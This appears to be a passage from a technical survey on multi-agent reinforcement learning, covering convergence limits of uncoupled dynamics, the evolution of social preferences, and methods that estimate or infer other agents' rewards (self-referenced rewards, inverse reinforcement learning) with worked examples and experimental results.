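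The guarantee requires many episodes in games of realistic size. Suppose each player has 8 actions, an episode lasts 50 steps, there are about 100 possible states at each step, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. For games that aren't zero-sum, Ablin and Cohen's bound guarantees an average gap between the players below 1 point per episode only after about 32 million episodes. In the zero-sum case, they prove that no learner can improve on their algorithm's rate by more than a constant factor.

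The symmetry condition also rules out most games played on a map. In Clean Up, an agent standing beside an apple earns 1 by stepping onto it, while an agent elsewhere earns nothing by making the same move. Swapping their actions in that state doesn't swap their rewards, even though both agents follow the same rules and earn the same reward for an apple.

### Learning that never settles

Even if no agent tries to deceive another and all of them follow the rule they were given, play may fail to reach an equilibrium. Dynamics are rules for how the players' strategies change over time, and they are uncoupled if each player's rule doesn't use the other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games that have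 exactly one.

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) restates Hart and Mas-Colell's argument for three players, then adapts it to quantum games. The players each have two actions and form a ring in which player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player gets 0 if it matches the next player, 1 if it plays its second action and the next player plays its first, and *a* if it plays its first and the next player plays its second. Here *a* is close to 1 and may differ between players.

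Three players can't all differ from the next one in the ring, so in equilibrium they must randomise. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if both its actions pay the same. If x₂ is the probability that player 2 plays its first action, this requires

a₁ · (1 − x₂) = x₂, so x₂ = a₁ / (1 + a₁)

Player 2's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 1's payoffs, not on its own. If every a is 1, all three players play their actions with equal probability. If a₁ rises to 1.1, player 2 must play its first action 52.4 percent of the time, even though its own payoffs have not changed.

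Suppose players 1 and 3 are each playing 50–50 and player 2 is at 52.4 percent. If a₁ is 1.1, this is the equilibrium, and player 2 should stay there. If a₁ is 1, player 2 should move back towards 50 percent. But player 2 has the same payoffs and sees the same strategies in both cases, so an uncoupled rule must do the same thing in both. Since player 2 must stay at the equilibrium in the first case, it must also stay at 52.4 percent in the second. The same reasoning applies to every small change in a₁, so player 2 can't respond to small displacements of its own strategy. By symmetry, players 1 and 3 can't respond to small displacements of theirs either.

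The Jacobian shows why this prevents stability. It is the three-by-three matrix that describes how each player's rate of change responds to small changes in each player's strategy. Its diagonal entries, which describe how players respond to changes in their own strategies, are all zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they add up to zero. They therefore can't all have negative real parts, which the equilibrium would need to attract nearby strategies at an exponential rate. In gradient play, for example, where each player moves in the direction that raises its own payoff, the eigenvalues are −1 and ½ ± 0.87i. The two with positive real parts make the strategies spiral away from equilibrium.

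The players in this argument have more information than agents usually do, since they see each other's exact probabilities as well as the actions drawn from them. But the theorem considers only smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies, and it requires the equilibrium to attract nearby strategies exponentially fast in every game of the family. A rule can still converge in a particular game. Fictitious play, for example, is uncoupled and finds the equilibrium in both Game A and Game B.

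### Ways around the theorem, and how long they take

Randomness and a little memory remove much of the problem. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that players that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds are almost certain to reach a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. Suppose each player repeats its action if everyone did the same thing in the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise picks at random. In Game A, two players using this rule would keep experimenting until they had played Top/Left twice in a row, and would then stay there. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs, because each checks only whether its own action was a best reply.

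Payoff-based rules, which use neither the other players' payoffs nor their actions, get close to equilibrium in a wide range of games. But Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong cite a proof by Yakov Babichenko that no single rule of this kind can lead to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one.

Random search is slow in large groups. With 20 players and two actions each, there are more than a million joint actions, and the players may have to find the right one by chance. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that no uncoupled rule can avoid this slowness in every game. In their setup, two people each know the payoffs of only some of the players and exchange messages to find an approximate equilibrium. Some two-player games with N actions per player require at least N^ε bits of communication, where ε is a positive constant,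 and some n-player games with two actions per player require at least 2^(εn) bits.

This limits learning because the players' actions are also messages. If a rule converged quickly, the two people could simulate it by telling each other which actions their players took, and so find the equilibrium by exchanging few bits. The number of rounds must therefore grow exponentially with the number of players in the worst case. This is true even if the players randomise and remember everything, the equilibrium only has to be approximate, and a small fraction of the players may do as they like. Finding the equilibrium is the hard part, since the players can check a proposed one with very little communication.

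Seeing the others' rewards during play wouldn't avoid the exponential bound, because an observed reward adds only a few bits to each round. The two people could include those bits in their messages, and the same argument would apply. To avoid the bound, players would have to know the others' payoff functions in advance. The bound isn't much use for predicting how long a particular group will take, because the theorem establishes only that some positive ε exists. If ε were 0.01, the bound for a hundred players would be 2 bits.

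Another way around Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is to use higher-order dynamics, in which a player responds to how fast the others' strategies are changing. Suppose each player in the ring uses gradient play but responds to a forecast of the next player's strategy, made by extending its current rate of change γ units of time ahead. The two eigenvalues that caused instability then have real parts proportional to ½ − γ, so the equilibrium is stable if γ is above ½. More generally, Jeff Shamma and coauthors showed that higher-order gradient dynamics can converge locally to any given isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action some probability, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong report. But no single version works in every game, so the designer has to know something about the game to pick one.

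Learning can fail to converge even when no payoffs are hidden. Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove found games in which, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong put it, every game dynamics fails to reach a Nash equilibrium from some starting points. This includes dynamics that use everyone's payoffs, so showing more rewards to a learning rule that fails to converge may not help. The result applies to strategies that change continuously in a way determined by their current values. It doesn't rule out the algorithm for an efficient learning equilibrium, whose players compute an equilibrium from the full payoff table and go straight to it.

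Players can also aim for a *correlated equilibrium*, in which their actions may depend on a shared signal and no player gains by disobeying its part of the signal if the others obey theirs. In the ring with every a equal to 1, the signal could be chosen at random from the six joint actions in which the players don't all play the same action. Each player would then differ from the next player two thirds of the time and average 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the Nash equilibrium. A player told to play its first action knows that the next player will play its second with probability 2/3, so it has no reason to disobey.

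Players don't need an actual signal to learn such an equilibrium. In one version of regret matching, each player looks back at the rounds when it used its current action, works out how much better each alternative would have done in them, and switches to it with a probability proportional to the difference. If all players do this, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. A player needs to know only its own payoff function and the others' past actions. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that the communication needed to find a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of players, if the number of actions is fixed.

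Reaching a correlated equilibrium doesn't solve social dilemmas. If every player has a dominant action, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for all players to choose their dominant actions. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can reach this equilibrium even when payoffs are hidden, but it consists of mutual defection.

### Whether agents that care about others survive

So far, the agents' objectives have been fixed. Economists have also asked which objectives would survive if agents that earned more became more common. Their answer depends on whether agents can see each other's preferences. In this research, an agent's *material payoff* determines how fast its type spreads, while its *preferences*, which may include a social term, determine how it acts. All agents know the material payoffs, but they may not know whether another agent cares about anything else.

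Suppose two agents choose how much effort to make. An agent that chooses x while the other chooses y gets a material payoff of

x · (1 + y/2) − x²/2

Suppose two agents each choose how much effort to make, and each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 2 and get a payoff of 2. A rare altruist gives the other agent's payoff a weight of one third. If its selfish partner can see this, the partner expects more effort from the altruist and makes more itself. The altruist chooses 2.5 and gets 2.19, while the partner chooses 2.25 and gets 2.53. Altruism still spreads, because nearly all selfish agents meet each other and get only 2.

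If the partner can't see that it is facing an altruist, it chooses 2 as usual. The altruist then chooses 2.33 and gets 1.94, less than the selfish agents get. Its preferences have changed only its own behaviour, and since 2 already gave it the highest payoff, any other choice makes it worse off.

Visibility can favour spite instead of altruism. If the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus, effort by one agent makes the other's effort less productive, and two selfish agents get 0.22 each. A visible altruist with the same weight gets 0.19. A visibly spiteful agent, which gives the other's payoff a weight of minus one third, gets 0.24, because its partner sees that it will put in more effort and responds by putting in less. Visible preferences survive if they change the other agent's behaviour in a way that benefits the agent who holds them.

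*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) presents a general model in which members of a population meet in small groups. When agents could see each other's preferences, some other-regarding preferences could spread among selfish agents. When preferences were hidden, selfish preferences were locally stable in nearly all standard settings, as long as the population formed many groups.

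*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) examines two-player games in which agents see each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. If they always see them, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and −5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets −10. A new type that cooperates only with its own kind could enter a population of defectors. It would get −5 against defectors, as they do, but 2 against its own kind, so it would spread. If preferences are hidden, the new type can't recognise its own kind. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and mutual defection is stable.

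Dekel and colleagues found that some inefficient equilibria that are stable when preferences are hidden become unstable when agents have any chance, however small, of seeing each other's preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each member of the new type recognises its own kind only 10 percent of the time, and otherwise defects. Two members would average about −4 when they met, which is still better than −5, and they would lose nothing against ordinary defectors, so the new type would still have an advantage.

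Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found an exception for hidden preferences, which is that selfishness isn't generally stable if agents are more likely than chance to meet their own kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, let s, the degree of sorting, be the probability that an agent of a rare type meets another of its type. A rare cooperator gets 2s − 10(1 − s) on average, which beats the defectors' −5 if s is above 5/12. Once cooperators are common, a rare defector gets −5s + 10(1 − s) on average, which is less than the cooperators' 2 if s is above 8/15. Above that level, cooperation can both spread and persist. Alger and Weibull showed that selection in such populations favours agents that give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do, with a weight equal to the degree of sorting.

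These models assume that agents play an equilibrium given their preferences and beliefs, which learning agents may not do. They still suggest that selecting trained agents by their own rewards will tend to remove a social term if other agents can't tell who has it. Self-play hides this risk because every agent meets copies of itself, which is the same as setting s to 1. An agent with a social term may therefore do well in self-play but be at a disadvantage against agents from other designers.

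## Estimating another agent's rewards from one's own

When an agent cannot see another agent's rewards, the simplest assumption is that they resemble its own. If it sees what the other agent did and what happened to that agent, it can estimate the other's reward as what it would have received in the same position. This estimate is correct if both agents get the same reward for the same event.

Games A and B show how this estimate can be wrong. Player 1 first has to decide which of its own actions corresponds to Left. Suppose it matches Left with Top and Right with Bottom. It then estimates player 2's payoff at Top/Left as its own payoff for playing Top against Left, which is 6, and player 2's payoff at Bottom/Left as its own payoff for playing Top against Right, which is 0. If it weights both players equally, then against Left, Top is worth 6 + 6 = 12 and Bottom is worth 5 + 0 = 5, so it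 plays Top, which is right in Game B but wrong in Game A. If it matches Left with Bottom instead, the totals become 7 and 10, so it plays Bottom and is right only in Game A.

### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, used the idea to stop a robot from harming bystanders that its reward function leaves out. They started from deep Q-learning, where a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, their program also constructs a state in which the two agents have swapped positions, and looks up what the learner would expect to earn from there. It then trains a second network, which chooses the actions, towards

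β · (r + γ · max Q(next state)) + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(next state with places swapped)

The selfishness weight β sets how much the learner's own return counts. At β = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at β = 0 the learner pursues only its estimate of the other agent's return. Taking the maximum also assumes that the other agent will act as the learner would, although in both experiments the other agent moved at random.

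In one experiment, a robot shared a room with a cat and earned 1 for each step it survived, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot, so selfish robots learned faster how to survive and harmed the cat more often. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. In the other experiment, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery each picked up was worth 1, the second 0.9, and so on. Their returns were most equal at β = 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

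Bussmann and colleagues coded the change of perspective by hand, and it worked even when the cat was outside the robot's view. Their method handles only one other agent and can't learn which rewards carry over. For example, a fall damages most bodies, but a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket that a cat would not. Others have used the same change of perspective for different purposes. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) runs the agent's own policy in the other's position to infer its goal, and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses perspective taking to decide how much reward to give away.

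An agent that can estimate its partner's need won't necessarily help. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulated an agent with access to food and a partner without it. Each agent's energy level produced a visible expression through the same function. The agent with food learned to infer its own energy level from its own expression, then applied this decoder to its partner's expression. On a small grid, the pair survived for about 340 steps when the agent received the decoded level only as an extra observation, about 2,150 when the partner's estimated need entered only the agent's objective, and about 2,800 with both. With an untrained decoder, the pair still survived for about 1,630 steps when the estimate entered only the objective, so some of the benefit didn't depend on reading the partner accurately.

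### A reward model fitted to one's own experience

Mohamed and colleagues combine this kind of estimate with the social terms that other methods compute from true rewards. During training, each agent sees every agent's observations and actions, and when episodes end, but only its own rewards. The agents exchange no messages, and after training each one acts only on its own observations.

Agent 1 first fits a model f₁ that predicts its own reward from a transition, which consists of an observation, the action taken and the next observation. It does this by minimising the squared error on its own transitions. It then applies the same model to agent 2's:

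estimated r₂(t) = f₁(agent 2's observation, action and next observation)

This works because each observation is centred on the agent that receives it, so an apple next to agent 2 looks the same in the model's input as an apple next to agent 1. In the main experiments, every agent also gets the same reward for the same event.

An agent can recognise a reward only if it has received that reward itself. An agent that settles into cleaning the river in Clean Up stops eating apples, so its recent data soon contain no apple rewards. Each agent therefore keeps up to 2,048 of its own transitions with nonzero rewards and continues to train its reward model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the reward model learns. The social term's error never affects the reward model's training, because an agent could otherwise improve its objective by changing its estimates instead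 of its behaviour.

The estimates then go into a running trace like the one that Hughes and colleagues compute from true rewards. A trace covers only the past, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if apples are about to grow. Mohamed and colleagues' optional *value look-ahead* adds what agent 1's critic expects from agent 2's next position:

score of agent 2 = trace + w · γ · V₁(agent 2's next observation), where w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

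The weight w puts the trace and the value on the same scale. With γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.9, an agent that earns a steady 1 per step has a trace of 10 and a value of 100, and w is 0.1, so each part contributes about 10. As written, the formula also applies to agent 1's own score. Equal prospects therefore cancel when an inequity-averse agent compares the two scores, and the look-ahead helps a cleaner only if the critic assigns a higher value to the cleaner's position than to the eater's.

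### Adding the estimate to the reward or to the policy update

In Self-Referenced Reward (SRR), the agent adds the social term to its reward, so the term affects both what the critic learns and how the policy changes. Self-Referenced Advantage (SRA) leaves the reward and the critic unchanged and modifies only the weight on each action in the policy update. In ordinary learning, that weight is the agent's own advantage.

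To do this, agent 1 calculates how much better agent 2's step went than agent 1's critic would have expected from agent 2's position:

estimated r₂(t) + γ · V₁(agent 2's next observation) − V₁(agent 2's observation)

It adds up these differences over the following steps, with later ones discounted, to get a cross score. Advantage Alignment also uses the other agent's advantage, but obtains it from a critic trained on that agent's true rewards. In SRA, a purely benevolent agent, which wants the others to do well and doesn't compare itself with them, weights its action by

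own advantage + α · (average cross score of the others)

after rescaling each score to a standard spread. If agent 1 pulls the lever in Escape Room and agent 2 walks out, agent 2's cross score is high and agent 1 becomes more likely to pull again. A cross score that agent 1's action had no effect on adds noise to the update but no bias, because it is as likely to accompany one action as another. SRA's update doesn't follow the gradient of any fixed objective, however, so there is no single quantity that it is known to maximise.

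Inequity aversion works better when it is part of the reward. Suppose an agent in a two-agent setting has a weight of 0.5 on being ahead. SRR penalizes a lead of 10 by 5 and a lead of 1 by 0.5, so the agent learns to avoid large leads. Under SRA, either lead puts half the weight on the agent's own score and half on the other agent's. SRA doesn't penalize being ahead, so the agent has no reason to stop extending its lead.

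Benevolence needs no comparison, since it only credits actions with what others gain, and SRA does this directly. Estimation errors also do less damage there, because they don't enter the critic's targets through a social reward. Social value orientation fits SRA less well, because its angle limits how much weight the others can get relative to the agent. With the settings selected for five agents in Escape Room, the others' average score counted about 1.2 times as much as the agent's own under social value orientation, and 3 times as much under benevolence.

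### How Mohamed and colleagues measured cooperation

The experiments use Escape Room with five agents, Clean Up with five and Commons Harvest with seven. Every agent learns independently with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Mohamed and colleagues compare SRR and SRA with plain PPO, which has no social term, and with learners that add the same social terms to their reward but compute them from the other agents' true rewards. They tuned each learner on three random seeds, then trained it from scratch on eight others. All the results come from a single preprint of October 2026.

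*Collective return* is the sum of the agents' average returns per episode. It doesn't show how they are divided, so Mohamed and colleagues also report the lowest agent's return and the *Nash welfare*:

Nash welfare = (product of (1 + return + c) over all N agents)^(1/N) − 1

Here c is 5 in Escape Room, where returns can be slightly negative, and 0 in the other games. Any return that is still negative after adding c counts as zero. In a three-agent version of Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards earned 585, 425 and 0. Their collective return was 1,010 and their Nash welfare was (586 · 426 · 1)^(1/3) − 1, or about 62. If they had split the same apples equally, their Nash welfare would have been 337. The returns are averages over many episodes, so agents that take turns at an unpleasant job count as sharing it.

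### Escape Room

Plain PPO agents never learned to pull the lever reliably. Benevolent and inequity-averse agents with true rewards both reached the maximum score of 17, as did inequity-averse SRR agents. Benevolent SRA agents averaged 15.7, while inequity-averse SRA agents stayed at 0.

Benevolent SRR agents without the look-ahead also stayed at 0. If nobody opens the door, no agent ever earns the 10 points for leaving, so no reward model learns to recognise that reward in another agent's transition. The look-ahead helps learning start because the critic already assigns different values to different positions. At every group size from two to twelve, at least one of sixteen self-referenced variants reached the optimum, but with five or more agents only two or three came within 10 percent of it. A configuration that works for one group may therefore not work for a larger one.

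Even the successful groups had fixed roles, with two agents earning 10 in every episode and three losing 1. To spread the losses, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and reduced the agent's reward for new gains when it had been ahead. With this change, inequity-averse SRR agents shared the lever on all eight seeds. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but the group's total fell to 13.1.

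The total fell because the agents couldn't agree on who should pull. In a related group of five, each agent pulled at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. Exactly three pulled 18 percent of the time, as would be expected if they chose independently. Replacing the private ledgers with one shared ledger of true returns barely changed the total for benevolent SRA agents, so they lacked coordination rather than information about rewards.

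### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

The table gives averages over the eight seeds, using the settings that had the highest collective return during tuning. "Poorest" is the lowest return among the agents.

| Social term | Rewards used, and where | Clean Up: total | Nash welfare | Poorest | Commons Harvest: total | Nash welfare | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | Own only | 248 | 37 | 5 | 211 | 30 | 28 |
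| Benevolence | True, in reward | 1,530 | 70 | 0 | 657 | 6 | 1 |
| Benevolence | Estimated, in reward | 1,512 | 85 | 0 | −1,604 | 15 | −522 |
| Benevolence | Estimated, in update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 | 416 | 36 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion | True, in reward | 964 | 178 | 96 | −1,935 | 0 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated, in reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 | 271 | 15 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated, in update | 590 | 102 | 40 | 212 | 30 | 27 |
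| Social value orientation | True, in reward | 1,405 | 65 | 5 | 744 | 27 | 3 |
| Social value orientation | Estimated, in update | 1,205 | 210 | 84 | 213 | 30 | 24 |

In Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards gathered the most apples, 1,530, but split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the very poorest ate nothing. Inequity-averse SRR agents with the look-ahead gathered about 12 percent less and shared both the apples and the work nearly equally, for a Nash welfare of 270 against 70. The difference in output is within the margin of error, but the difference in welfare is not. (One true-reward learner, with a setting chosen for its Nash welfare, later gathered 1,710 apples on the held-out seeds, but it too left its poorest agent with nothing.)

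Hiding the rewards doesn't by itself make the division fairer. Benevolent SRR agents use the same kind of estimates as SRA agents, yet they divided the apples almost as unequally as the agents with true rewards. A designer who wants both benevolence and a fair division should therefore put the estimates in the policy update, even though the agents then collect fewer apples.

It is also unclear why the inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards (1,353 against 964). Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten look far ahead of one that is cleaning, so agents with a strong penalty on being ahead stop eating. They say they haven't tested this explanation directly. The look-ahead could account for the whole advantage, since only the self-referenced agents had it and it roughly doubled their output. With seven agents, however,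 SRR without the look-ahead gathered 1,069 apples, while inequity-averse agents with true rewards gathered 345. With three agents, those with true rewards did better, gathering 820 against 664 for SRR with the look-ahead. The tuned weights differed as well.

In Commons Harvest, agents gathered more apples when they used each other's true rewards than when they estimated them with SRA. With true rewards, agents with a social value orientation gathered 744 apples and benevolent agents gathered 657, compared with 416 for benevolent SRA agents and 211 for plain PPO agents. SRA agents still learned restraint, since they ate their apples at step 195 on average, while plain PPO agents ate theirs at step 46. But the gains from true rewards can be very unequal. In the benevolent group with true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples.

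The large negative totals in the table come from agents firing beams at each other. Their margins of error run to thousands of points, so they show that a learner can collapse but not how severe the collapse usually is. Nash welfare is also a poor guide to cooperation in this game, because a control that only rescales the agent's own reward scored 42 on it, higher than any learner with a social term.

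### Where the estimates fail

The beam may explain why estimation was hardest in Commons Harvest. Being hit gives a reward of -50 and an apple gives 1, so squared-error training penalises a model as much for missing one hit as for missing 2,500 apples. The reward model in this game also uses image features that the network learned for choosing actions, and these features may not show rewards clearly.

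Mohamed and colleagues repeated the Clean Up and Commons Harvest experiments with each agent seeing only a 15-by-15 window around itself. They retuned every learner and trained it for longer. With this narrower view, inequity-averse SRR agents that had the look-ahead but no memory gathered no apples in Clean Up. Benevolent SRA agents still gathered about 1,280, and 1,725 when they had a memory.

The reward estimates correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 or above, so they did not cause the failure. When Mohamed and colleagues removed the look-ahead and kept the same weights, the agents gathered 111 apples. When they added the look-ahead to inequity-averse agents with true rewards, the agents gathered none, while a separately tuned version without it gathered 573. The critic learned its values from agent 1's own observations, and agent 2's window may show a part of the map that agent 1 rarely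 visits. If the critic's value for that position is wrong, an inequity-averse agent reacts to a gap that doesn't exist. A designer should therefore check the critic's values as well as the reward estimates before using the look-ahead.

Self-referenced learners also lost their fairness advantage in one partial-view test, where agents with a memory trained for twice as long in Commons Harvest. The self-referenced learners barely improved with the extra training, while benevolent agents given true rewards kept improving. In the benevolent agents' fairer setting, the poorest agent ended up better off than with any self-referenced learner.

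Because the model predicts average rewards, an inequity-averse agent that relies on it can also miss real inequality, as in the coin-toss example. The main experiments don't test this, because each agent's rewards come from events visible in its own transition.

All these experiments give agent 1 the observations and actions of every other agent during training. Mohamed and colleagues argue that an agent could get this information by watching. That is reasonable when every agent sees the whole map, but with a 15-by-15 window, agent 1 receives agent 2's view of places that agent 1 can't see. Two rival car makers would have to share their camera recordings to train this way, even if they kept their reward functions secret. Computation also grows with the square of the number of agents, because each agent evaluates every agent's transitions.

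### Agents with different values

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the assumption of similar rewards has to hold exactly. The paper's agent predicts how the other agent will respond to each of its actions, then adds to its Q-value the value it would get if the two swapped actions. The formula swaps the actions but not the state, which is harmless in a matrix game, but on a map it scores the other agent's move from the wrong position.

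In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting the other, 0 for being exploited and 1 for mutual defection. Agent 2 gets 7, 9, −4 and −2 for the same outcomes. The agents still learned to cooperate. Suppose agent 1 gives both agents equal weight, expects agent 2 to cooperate, and uses its own payoffs to estimate agent 2's. It then values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4, while the true totals are 10 and 0. Both estimates of agent 2's payoff are off by 4, but agent 1 makes the right choice because the payoffs have the same order for both agents. Morri and colleagues state this shared order as a condition of their method, and Games A and B don't satisfy it.

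The same weights also favor cooperating with a defector (0 + 4) over defecting (1 + 1), so the agent is easy to exploit. A selfish PPO learner averaged 3.7 per round against the purely cooperative agent, which averaged 0.7. Morri and colleagues therefore gave their agent a second policy, which tries to lower the other's estimated return. The agent switches to this policy for a while after the other's actions have reduced its own return too much. With switching, the pair's combined average was 5.99 out of a possible 6. In a small version of Clean Up, switching was not clearly better than always using the cooperative policy.

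Mohamed and colleagues ran a similar test in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents. The self-referenced agents couldn't see this difference, but they still divided the returns more evenly than the agents with true rewards. Under benevolence, the poorest agent earned 101 with self-referenced rewards and 1 with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, it earned 224 and 117, respectively.

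This doesn't show that misjudging other agents' values is harmless. Even the agents with true rewards, which could see who valued apples more, didn't act on it. In every group, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much. Apples were also good for every agent, so an agent that misjudged how much another valued them still knew which outcomes would help. The mistake would matter more if the agents wanted different things, such as apples of different colours.

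## Inferring another agent's rewards from its behaviour

An agent that can't see another agent's rewards may be able to infer them from that agent's behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given the rewards. Unlike a reward model fitted to the observing agent's own experience, IRL doesn't assume that the two agents value the same things, but it does need an assumption about how the observed agent chooses.

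Most methods assume that the agent usually picks its best action, and that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

probability of action a = exp(Q(a)/τ) / (sum of exp(Q(b)/τ) over all actions b)

Q(a) is the return the agent expects after taking action a, and the temperature τ controls how noisy its choices are. As τ approaches zero, the agent always picks its best action.

Suppose player 1 knows that it is in Game A or Game B and thinks the two equally likely. Player 2 is self-interested, anticipates player 1's move correctly and chooses by this formula with τ = 1. In Game B, player 2 practically never plays Left. In Game A, it plays Left 99.97 percent of the time against Top and 73 percent of the time against Bottom. A single Left shows that the game is A, and a single Right against Top makes it almost certain that the game is B. A single Right against Bottom raises the probability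 of Game B only to 79 percent, and three in a row raise it to 98 percent. Player 1 learns faster by playing Top because player 2 then has 8 points at stake in Game A, compared with 1 against Bottom.

### What behaviour leaves open

Player 1 will usually have more than two payoff tables to consider. Dividing player 2's payoffs in Game A by ten, as in the earlier rescaling test, makes a player 1 that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs switch from Bottom to Top. But Left still gives player 2 a higher payoff than Right in both rows, so a player 2 that maximises its own payoff behaves as before. Player 1's right choice depends on whether player 2's payoffs are more or less than half their original size, and player 2's moves don't reveal that.

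Player 1 can infer the scale of player 2's payoffs from player 2's mistakes only if it already knows the temperature τ, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of payoffs to τ. With the smaller payoffs and τ = 1, player 2 would play Left against Top only 69 percent of the time, and it would do the same with the original payoffs and τ = 10.

Economists have long faced the same difficulty in comparing utilities between people. A man's choices may show that he prefers tea to coffee, but not that tea matters more to him than to his neighbour. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the preferences it represents. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019) conclude in *Empathic Autonomous Agents* that agents can resolve a conflict of interests only if they share a system of values that makes their utilities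 comparable.

Player 2's behaviour also doesn't reveal which move it would like player 1 to make. This matters even more for cooperation, because a social term depends on it. Player 2's moves show only how it ranks its own actions after each move by player 1. Suppose its payoffs in the Top row of Game A were each 10 points higher, so 19 for Left and 11 for Right. Left would still be 8 points better than Right, so player 2 would behave the same at any temperature. But the total at Top/Left would now be 25, against 16 at Bottom/Left, so player 1 should play Top.

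*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits an observed policy π:

reward(s, a) = f(s) + τ · log π(a | s) − γ · (average of f over the states that may follow)

Here f can be almost any function of the state s. In a single round of Game A, the state is player 1's move and no other state follows, so the last term disappears and f is one free number per row. With τ = 1, setting f(Top) = 9.0003 and f(Bottom) = 11.31 recovers player 2's true payoffs, but any other two numbers explain player 2's behaviour equally well.

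A well-known case of this ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which assigns every state a potential. On each move, the agent receives an extra reward equal to γ times the potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. For example, an agent might gain about 5 for entering an orchard and lose 5 for leaving it. It can't gain by going in and out, so its best policy doesn't change. An observer that adds up both agents' discounted rewards isn't misled either, because the extra rewards cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state. But an inequity-averse observer would think the agent in the orchard was 5 points better off.

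The formula above uses an average over possible next states instead of the state agent 2 actually enters, and this can mislead even an observer that only adds up the inferred rewards. The average depends on agent 1's behaviour, which helps determine the state agent 2 reaches next. If agent 1 infers agent 2's rewards and then changes its own behaviour, the old averages are wrong and the extra terms no longer cancel.

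Recent work has improved the estimation of rewards, but more data on the same behaviour doesn't remove the limits on what can be learned from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that shaping shifts the numbers inside the exponential by the same amount for every action in a state, so the likelihood of the data doesn't change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to very general state and action spaces, and still finds that behaviour leaves two things undetermined, potential shaping and the rewards in situations the agent never reaches. If player 1 always plays Top, for example, player 2's payoffs in the Bottom row could be anything.

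Observing different behaviour can reveal more about an agent's rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant if it sees suitable agents with different discount rates, or sees behaviour under the same rewards but different dynamics. If player 2 in Game A could choose between a player 1 committed to Top and a player 1 committed to Bottom, it would earn 9 against the first and 11 against the second. Its choice would therefore reveal the difference between the rows that ordinary play hides.

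The remaining constant doesn't affect the choices of a player that adds payoffs, but it can affect those of an inequity-averse player. With α = 5 and β = 0.5, if player 2 plays Left in Game A, player 1 prefers Top (utility −9) to Bottom (−25). If all of player 2's payoffs are 6 lower, player 1 prefers Bottom (5) to Top (4.5).

Some selfish methods can work with rewards inferred from behaviour. In a single round, LOLA needs to know how player 2's return changes with player 2's own policy. Adding an amount to player 2's rewards that depends only on player 1's move doesn't affect this relationship, and rescaling the rewards only changes the length of the imagined learning step. LOLA with opponent modelling estimates player 2's policy, so it would still need IRL to infer the rewards from that policy. A Reciprocator, however, needs to know how much its own move helped or hurt player 2, so inferred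 rewards may mislead it completely.

### Choosing a scale and a zero point

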